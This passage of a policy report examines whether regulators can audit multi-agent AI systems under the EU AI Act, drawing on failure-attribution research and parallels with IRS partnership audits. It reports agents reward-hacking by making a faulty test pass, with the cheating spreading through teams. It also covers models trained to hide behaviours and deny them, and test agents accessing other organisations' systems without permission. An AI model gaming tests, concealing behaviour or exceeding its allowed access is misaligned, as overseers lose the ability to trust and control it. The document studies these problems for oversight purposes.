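The bigger weakness is practical, because under internal control the company that wants to sell an agent also decides whether the agent's drift is traceable. A careful provider that looks for drift and finds it can't trace it will hold the product back, while a careless one that never looks will have no evidence of a problem and will sign the declaration and start selling. If nobody inspects, the rule mostly removes careful companies' products, and the agents still on sale could be worse on average than they would be without the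 rule. It would help if large employers asked vendors for proof before buying, and some may, but many will probably settle for the vendor's own declaration.

The rule becomes much more useful once an authority inspects. National authorities will be able to demand documents, visit premises without warning, take a product off the market and review systems that providers have classified as not high-risk. Proving that a three-company pipeline treats older people unfairly could take months, but an authority might need only a few days to establish that a provider kept no record of how its agent's behaviour changed. On Nannini and colleagues' reading, that missing record would be enough for a violation. Complex agents could therefore be easier to penalise than people worried about audits assume.

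### Fixed products, shared responsibility and divided authorities

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem goes beyond drift. In their view, the Act assumes that an AI product has clear boundaries and stable risks, and that each company involved has a distinct role. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings, many of which the buyer can change after the sale. They want regulators to pay more attention to the settings where agents work and to use other areas of law that already govern those settings, such as contract and tort.

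Part of this criticism applies only weakly to a hiring agent, because its tools may change but its purpose is still hiring, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The criticism applies more strongly when a system's purpose changes, as when a manager asks a general office assistant to sort through a pile of CVs.

Their point about responsibility applies more directly. Under the Act, information should pass down a chain from the developer of a model to the provider of a system to the employer. In a pipeline that the employer assembled, the ranking company also needs information from the interview company, such as how it writes its notes and whether that has changed lately. The Act's duties to share information apply mainly between suppliers and their customers, but the interview company may be neither supplier nor customer of the ranking company, so the two may have no contract.

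Enforcement is also split between authorities. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check product safety, will generally enforce the duties for high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the search company developed the general-purpose model inside its agent, the AI Office would supervise that agent. If the interview and ranking companies rent their models, a national authority would supervise their agents and the AI Office would supervise the underlying models. An investigation of one unfair shortlist could therefore involve both authorities. A vendor that trained a small model just to score CVs would deal only with the national authority.

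Authorities can run joint investigations, so this division is more likely to delay enforcement than to make it impossible. But somebody has to notice that two investigations concern the same pipeline. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that the Act already requires companies to provide.

The European Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, and it sees less need for change. But it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says it will consider further strategies if needed. It has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

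The hiring example supports the Commission's position on coverage, since every agent in the pipeline probably falls under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues could accept this and still make most of their argument, because their strongest objections are about how duties are divided once the law applies. Several companies each have duties for part of a system, and it is unclear who has them for the whole system.

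### The position in December 2026

The duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June, Parliament and the Council approved an amending law that postponed the duties for hiring and the other uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Matheson (2026) explains that the Commission needed more time to put technical standards, tools and guidelines in place.

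The standards matter because a provider that follows one can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act, once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The bodies writing the standards were aiming to finish them by the end of 2026. They were apparently still working on them in late November, when Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

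The finished standards may help the vendor of a CV scorer more than the companies in a pipeline. Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 drafts didn't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that carries over between sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while running. A provider that follows every standard may still have to work out how to handle these itself.

The guidelines on classification are late too. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it seems not to have appeared by early December.

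Even after the duties start, the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date for the duties. If the cut-off moves to the new start date, companies have until December 2027 to put systems on the market under the exemption.

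This exemption could favour simple systems, because a CV scorer that nobody redesigns could stay exempt for years. Companies are likely to redesign their agents often, and each significant redesign brings an agent under the Act. Gradual drift does not end the exemption, even when an agent's behaviour changes a great deal, because its design stays the same.

There is no record yet of enforcement against high-risk systems, simple or complex. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but this can't have tested the high-risk duties because they don't yet apply. Evidence on whether European authorities examine pipelines as often as single tools is unlikely before 2028.

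## Testing and tracing systems made of several agents

Until European authorities open their first cases, research is the best evidence of what they could establish. An examiner investigating the hiring pipeline has to show that its shortlists are unfair and then work out which agent made them so, and the second task looks much harder than the first.

### What developers publish

An examiner would probably start with the tests that developers have already run, but for most agents the public can't see any. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that were open to the public, could take several actions without help, and either attracted many searches or came from a large or prominent developer.

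Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents (83%). They found documented outside testing for three (10%) and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's risks and tests (the number is given as two in one passage of the paper). A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The researchers warn that regulators who rely on a model's card could be falsely reassured.

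The gaps were largest among agents for businesses, the group most similar to a hiring agent. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent. They found nothing for 66% of the entries for business agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. Vendors of business software tend to treat safety as data security. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that its agent builder had undergone a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, but published neither the method nor the results.

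The Index uses only public information, so it may miss tests that developers ran but didn't publish, which an authority could demand. It also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as recruitment, and is nearly a year old. Almost all the agents it covers ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so what an examiner learns about one model should often be useful in the next case.

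### Why testing each agent is not enough

Even if an authority obtains every test report and finds that every agent passed, the agents could still fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In one of their hypothetical examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The last three agents do their jobs correctly with the number they receive, so each would pass a test of its own work. A test of the forecasting agent would catch the error only if it included that sort of chart.

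Having agents check one another helps less than it seems to if they all run on the same model. Suppose a bank uses five fraud detectors, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one fraud in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they share a model and miss exactly the same frauds, all five miss one in ten. Testing each detector separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

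These examples are invented, but there is evidence that real systems fail in similar ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, which found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Reid and colleagues also assume that one organisation controls all the agents. If three companies control them, there may be nobody with the authority to test them together.

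Testing the whole pipeline has a different weakness. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an audit of a finished application can show that something went wrong without showing why. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the exchange ends with a formal report on the employee. Each company involved sees only the components it runs.

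This argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and it matters less to a regulator than to an engineer. A regulator can use the matched applications described in the previous section to show that a shortlist is unfair, and doesn't need to know why until it decides whom to fine or what fixes to order. The more serious difficulty is that agents choose some of their tools while they run, so a test result may not hold next month.

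### An experiment on cheating in teams

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives evidence that agents can behave much worse in a group than alone. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most using one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at passing that test and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

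When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a teammate cheat, because the team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated (44%), so the sentence alone accounts for nearly half of the jump. In a comparison that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96%. An examiner who tested the model without the customer's instructions would also miss the effect of the added sentence.

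Catching the cheats didn't fully stop the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted any cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

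Some models may not have this weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Nobody seems to have tested whether an interview agent that reads another agent's unfair notes starts to write unfair notes itself. But the results are a good reason to test agents with the instructions and shared records they will have when deployed.

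### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Failure attribution means reading the record of a failed run to identify which agent and which step caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems to measure how well AI models can do this.

They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The right answer is the agent and step of the earliest decisive error. This definition is convenient but may not match legal responsibility. In the factory example, the forecasting agent gets all the blame because it made the earliest error. But the purchasing agent could also have prevented the loss by questioning the tenfold jump in demand, so a court might well divide the responsibility.

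People also find the task hard. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

Most of the failures came from teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question, with records of at most ten steps. The rest came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose records had up to 130 steps. On Magentic-One's longest records, every method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the exact step close to 0% of the time.

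AI models have since become much better at this. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method on the same failures. The table compares the two studies' results when the diagnosing model isn't given the correct answer to the original question.

| | Generated teams: right agent | Generated teams: exact step | Hand-built team: right agent | Hand-built team: exact step |
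|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best result for each task in Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025, random guessing found the exact step in the generated teams' short records more often than any of the methods did. Most of the progress since then seems to come from better models. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the entire record at once, it found the exact step for 13.5% of the generated teams' failures. Bakish and colleagues did much the same with Opus 5 and got 46.4%. Their own method added nine percentage points. In that method, one agent draws a graph showing whose work each agent reused, and another follows the links backwards from the failure, checking each one against the original record.

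An earlier method called CHIEF did better on one measure, naming the right agent in 72.4% of the hand-built team's failures.

Some methods have scored much higher, but on easier tests. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step 90.9% of the time in Who&When Pro, a large collection of failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created these failures by inserting errors into successful runs. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on naturally occurring failures, it found the exact step only 27.1% of the time.

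Inserted errors may be easier to spot, but other differences probably contributed too. Records of natural failures averaged 27 steps, compared with about six for inserted ones, so there were more places to look for the error. The researchers also had only 218 natural failures to work with, compared with 6,257 inserted ones. Even so, the 27% result is probably a better guide to what an examiner could expect from a real pipeline.

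There is some direct evidence that failures are harder to trace in systems with several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", with little room left to improve. This supports the worry about pipelines, although these failures too come from inserted errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cautions that a method can score well partly because labelled errors tend to fall at certain positions in a record, and that many collections assume each failure has one clear cause.

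An unfair shortlist may be easier to trace than a single failed task, because it is a pattern across many applicants. Even the weak methods of 2025 all correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. An authority could also count how many people each agent lets through. Suppose it creates 1,000 profiles of younger people and 1,000 matching profiles of older people. The search agent finds 400 from each group, the interview agent lets through 200 from each, and the ranking agent shortlists 50 younger people and 40 older ones.

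The counts suggest that the problem is in the ranking agent, but the interview agent may have written worse notes about the older people it passed. To check, the examiner could give the ranking agent the same notes again with only the ages changed. If its choices stay the same, the problem is probably in the notes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of experiment. The software changes one step in a record, reruns the rest several times, and measures how much the outcomes change. It can also divide the blame when two steps cause a failure together. In a simulation in which Shah made two steps jointly responsible, it gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. This could help with the "many-hands problem", but a real dispute is much messier than a simulation with known causes. The examiner would also need all three hiring companies to keep the versions of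 their agents that were running at the time.

### What an auditor can learn from questions alone

Outside auditors often can't see any records and can only submit inputs and read the answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what this kind of access can guarantee.

Godinot and colleagues consider a model that answers yes or no for each person on a finite list, and an auditor who wants to measure how much the rate of yes answers differs between two groups. The auditor knows which group each person belongs to and can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Answers already given stay fixed. They assume the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, so the auditor cannot be certain of its answer for anyone who has not been tested. Under that assumption, they prove that no way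 of choosing the questions gives a stronger guarantee than picking the same number of people from each group at random.

They measure the guarantee by the gap between the highest and lowest possible values of the difference, given the answers so far:

remaining gap = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

Before the auditor asks any questions, the difference between the two groups' rates of yes answers can be anywhere from −1 (everyone in group B gets a yes and no one in group A does) to +1 (the reverse), so the gap between the lowest and highest possible differences is 2. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the auditor tests 100 from each. The gap falls only to 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, because the model could still output yes for all 900 untested people in one group and no for all 900 in the other. The gap would be the same whichever 100 people the auditor chose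 from each group.

The gap describes the worst case, and ordinary random sampling still gives a good estimate of how a particular model behaves. With 1,100 matched applications from each group, as in the previous section's example, an auditor could measure the difference in shortlisting rates to within about 3.5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But that estimate is useful only if the auditor tests the same model that is used on applicants, which isn't always the case. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

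Few real models can produce every possible pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues therefore extended the result to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers while remaining fairly accurate on everyone else. They ran experiments with four fairly simple types of model on three datasets, the largest with 22,268 people. The guarantee tended to be weaker for more flexible models. They did not test language models, which are generally far more flexible than those they tested.

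The theorem's limit depends on how flexible a model is, not on how many agents a system has. A CV scorer built on a large language model could face much the same limit as the three-company pipeline. A scorer that just adds up points for experience and qualifications is easier to audit by asking questions, because each answer narrows down how it could treat other applicants. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about audits of modern AI in general, but not an extra reason to worry about pipelines.

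The theorem also leaves out most of what a regulator could demand, including the model's internals, its training data and its logs. Godinot and colleagues hope that their result will persuade lawmakers to give regulators this access. A log of the decision on every past applicant would be especially useful, because the auditor would in effect have tested 100% of both groups, and the gap would be 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. If the log is accurate, the auditor can calculate how the system treated past applicants rather than estimate it.

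### Cheaper audits and better records

The most hopeful answer to the worry about complexity is that AI can do much of the examining. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. They then built an AI investigator that uses auditing tools without human help. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

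This shows that software can do at least some of the searching that an examiner would otherwise do. But the audits' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Each target was a single model, so *AuditBench* doesn't test whether an investigator can find a fault that appears only when several agents work together. All 56 models also had hidden behaviours, whereas an authority would presumably examine many systems that comply with the law, so it would also need to know how often the investigator raises a false alarm.

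The potential savings are large. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the most expensive automated method used about 149,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per record. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs about $1.50, compared with about $23 for 27 minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour. But that method found the exact step only 12.3% of the time. The 2026 methods are far more accurate, but on the hand-built team, Bakish and colleagues' method still named the wrong agent in more than a third of cases. In a pipeline owned by three companies, that could mean accusing the wrong company. For now, these tools seem better suited to deciding which records a person should read first than to proving who was at fault.

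Examiners of software may also get better evidence than examiners of company accounts. A tax examiner who traces income through layers of partnerships has to rely on what people chose to write down, and can't run the year again with one transaction changed. Software can record every message between agents, and an examiner can sometimes run it again. More detailed records seem to help. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), methods tested on an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, did up to 76.5% better with full records, which include what each agent received, than with records of outputs alone. TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), is built from systems that researchers can run again.

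But such records exist only if companies choose to keep them or the law requires it, as the EU's logging duties eventually will for high-risk systems. Staufer and colleagues found that only ten of the 30 agents they studied gave users a detailed record of actions along with the agent's visible reasoning. Even these records may not explain why an agent acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually caused its behaviour, according to research cited by Vaid.

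Matching records from different companies is another problem. Only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests with a digital signature that the receiving site could check. Without similar signatures between hiring agents, the interview company could deny sending the notes that the ranking company says it received, and an examiner with both logs might not be able to tell which company was right.

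## The EU's 2026 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agent incidents

The EU can't yet enforce its duties for hiring software, but it has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Some of its first questions concerned advanced agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the strongest case so far against the worry that complexity keeps regulators away, because if it did, these agents should have been among the last systems they asked about.

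### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for breaching them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act. The Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that such evaluations can include access to source code.

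The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company solely for refusing to answer, and its powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

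Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties to address "systemic risks", including cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions agents among the products that companies build on these models. Because these duties apply to the model, the AI Office can ask about connected agents without first deciding whether they are one system or several. That removes one of the main difficulties with the hiring pipeline, at least for the model's provider.

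### From the incidents to a possible investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions.

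*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported two days later that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. This weakens the case a little, because a company could receive a request without having had any trouble with agents. The AI Office was questioning much of the industry, and copyright was among its topics. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

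At first the Commission confirmed how many companies had received requests but did not name them. *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with the German news agency dpa. Several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

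On 14 October, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the questions to the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

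By late November the questions were much more specific. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, while Mätzler dates the first requests to August. The Commission most likely sent general questions in August and followed up on the incidents in the autumn.

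So the authority knew about these agents and selected them, which are two of the six stages between a violation and a sanction. It hasn't yet shown that it can examine them closely enough to find a fault, and it hasn't fined anyone.

### How the Commission found out

Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that the European Commission learned of the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both briefed it privately before making them public. No inspector found the problem, and it wasn't found through a conformity assessment, which the AI Act doesn't require for general-purpose models.

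The companies had good reasons to come forward. Providers of the most advanced models have to report serious incidents, and Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable, although future ones may not be. Victims could also have gone public themselves. Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, so disclosure isn't limited to two unusually open companies.

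Companies have less incentive to report a failure when nobody outside is likely to notice it. Suppose a company that reports a failure has a 20% chance of a €5 million fine, an average cost of €1 million. If it keeps quiet and the authority finds out, it will certainly pay €10 million. Keeping quiet then costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Discovery is more likely after a break-in, which the affected company may well notice, than after a search agent fails to find an applicant, who won't notice anything.

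Companies that disclose may also draw more scrutiny than those that stay silent, as in New York, where the city reviewed only companies known to have posted audits. The EU is better placed because a developer that hides a reportable incident breaks the law, but the authority still has to find out that an incident happened.

The AI Office has opened other ways to find out, including a tool for complaints about AI systems it supervises and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model to report the model's provider. Neither suits the three-company hiring pipeline very well. Unless its companies trained their own general-purpose models, complaints about their agents belong with national authorities. The interview company could use the second channel to report the developer of its model, but not the ranking company.

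The whistleblower tool is more promising because people who work with AI system providers can use it, as well as those who work with model developers. An engineer at the ranking company could report that older applicants were disappearing from the shortlists. But the engineer would have to notice the pattern first, and the cause might be in another company's agent.

### Whether the Act covers a model still under test

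The Commission can send questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because both offer general-purpose models in the EU. It is less clear whether the Commission can penalise them for what happened during a test.

The argument for the companies rests on the Act's wording. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and it defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the duties to test models, report serious incidents and maintain security all seem to depend on a model being placed on the market. If so, a company may not owe those duties for a dangerous model it keeps in the laboratory. The Act also has a general exemption for research and testing before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think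 this puts the incidents outside the Act's scope.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the violation would be the developer's poor preparation for the test, whatever the model's status.

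The exemption for testing before release may apply to some models and not others. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling it, the exemption is hard to apply. A model that has never been released fits the exemption much better, and the companies seem to have the stronger argument in that case.

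The Commission might also argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and the agents reached real organisations. But "testing in real-world conditions" seems to mean deliberate trials outside the laboratory, which doesn't clearly cover an agent that leaves a test environment by accident.

Timing could also complicate a fine. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching duties that already applied. A company could therefore object to a fine for conduct in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor security had continued into August or later, so its November question about what the companies had changed may matter.

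None of these arguments depends on complexity. A small model under test would get the same exemption as a large team of agents. The gap still matters for advanced agents, because developers test their most capable ones long before selling them and may decide never to sell some.

### A small staff for a large job

Stan reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, and other counts are close. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 people, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. Agence Europe had reported in June that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

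The unit has 36 people for more than 30 companies, or roughly one person per company. They share the reading with the compliance team but also have to evaluate models, and a formal investigation takes far more work than a questionnaire. If the Office assigned five of them to each of two investigations, it would take more than a quarter of the unit.

The Office is gaining capacity slowly. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that it was expanding by 38 people, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control. Most panel members work at universities, so they can advise on an investigation more easily than run one.

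With so few staff, the Office has to trust much of what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena writes that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose those decisions. An examiner who received every document might still not know which tests the developer had chosen not to run.

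The staff shortage also affects whom the Office examines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This makes sense if those models could do the most damage. A lack of staff can therefore lead an authority to examine advanced systems, whereas people who worry about audits assume it will lead authorities to examine easy ones.

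### Large developers and unknown firms

The EU questioned OpenAI and Anthropic even though their agent systems were complex. Both are large companies that regulators already watched, and each had published an account of what went wrong. Together, these factors meant that regulators didn't have to search for the agents, but this case doesn't show how much each factor helped.

The agents were also complex in a different way from the hiring pipeline, because they could behave unpredictably but their owners were easy to identify. According to Soares, OpenAI's agent ran on two of the company's own models, so the AI Office could start by asking one company what it knew, while an authority investigating the hiring pipeline would have to start with three.

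The situation of a two-person firm that connects rented agents is even less like this case. A national authority would generally be responsible for such a firm. The day after the AI Office's powers began, the Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement depends on giving those authorities enough resources. If the firm's pipeline rejected older applicants, there would be no hacked company to alert anyone, and the firm might not know it had anything to report.

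## United States partnerships: complex structures and few audits

US partnerships may be the taxpayers that most resemble a pipeline of AI agents. One partnership can own part of another, which can own part of a third, and income may pass through all of them before it reaches anyone who pays tax on it. *Modernizing partnership taxation* (2024) reports that partnerships earn almost 30% of US business income, more than double their share in the 1980s. The national tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits very few large partnerships, and most of those audits result in no changes.

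### How income reaches the owners

A partnership usually pays no income tax. It files a return and sends each partner and the IRS a form showing that partner's share of the income. If a partnership earns $1 million, a person who owns 30% of it reports $300,000 of income on their own tax return. If the 30% owner is another partnership, it also pays no tax and divides the $300,000 among its own partners. Each level of ownership is called a tier.

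Tiers make it hard to work out where income came from and who owes tax on it. In *Large Partnerships* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example with ten tiers, in which income passes through eight partnerships before reaching one of its owners. An IRS official told GAO that several real partnerships had more than 50 tiers. Ownership percentages may not show each partner's share of the income, because partners can agree to divide some kinds of income differently. An examiner may have to read each partnership's agreement in the chain.

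Ownership can also run in a circle. Suppose partnership A earns $100,000 from its business. A person owns 80% of A, and partnership B owns the other 20%. A owns half of B, and a second person owns the other half. B's only income is its share of A's, so:

A's income = $100,000 + 0.5 × B's income

B's income = 0.2 × A's income

Solving the two equations gives incomes of $111,111 for A and $22,222 for B. The first person owes tax on $88,889 and the second on $11,111, which correctly adds up to $100,000. But the two partnerships' returns show a total of $133,333. An examiner who reads A's return sees $11,111 from B and has to look at B to learn that the money came from A.

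GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) reports that, in practice, circular relationships can pass through many partnerships, and some lead into a different tax year. Between 2011 and 2012, the average number of partners in a large partnership rose from about 56,000 to 530,000. IRS officials said that one big new circular relationship contributed significantly to the increase.

### Few audits and few changes

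GAO counted a partnership as large if it had at least $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners. For tax year 2007, the IRS audited 109 of 7,865 large partnerships, or 1.4%. For 2019, it audited 54 of 20,052, or 0.3%. The number of large partnerships with 20 or more tiers rose from 36 in 2002 to more than 6,000 in 2019, almost a third of the total.

Most of the audits left the return as the partnership had filed it. This share, the no-change rate, was almost 81% for tax years 2010 to 2018, more than double the rate for large corporations. Multiplying the audit rate by the share of audits that did change something gives a rough chance that an audit would change a large partnership's return:

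54/20,052 × 0.19 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

The two rates come from different years, and the IRS could still have opened more audits for 2019 after GAO's count. The result also doesn't measure the chance of catching a violation, because many of the 20,052 partnerships may have obeyed the law and some of the changes were in the partnerships' favour.

In 2014, GAO reported that the IRS had audited 0.8% of large partnerships in fiscal year 2012, compared with 27.1% of corporations with at least $100 million in assets. The asset threshold roughly holds size constant, so this is some of the best evidence that complex structures can escape audits even when their owners are rich. But partnerships and corporations differ in more than complexity. For instance, a corporation pays its own tax, so the IRS doesn't have to pursue its owners. GAO also didn't report audit rates by number of tiers, so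 its figures can't show whether a partnership with 20 tiers was less likely to be audited than one with two.

IRS officials blamed the falling audit rate on their budget. Staff for audits and collection fell by almost 30% between fiscal years 2007 and 2019, and audit rates fell for individuals and large corporations too. But the growth in the number of partnerships mattered at least as much. If the IRS had kept auditing 109 large partnerships a year, the rate would still have dropped to about 0.5%.

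### How a time limit protects complex structures

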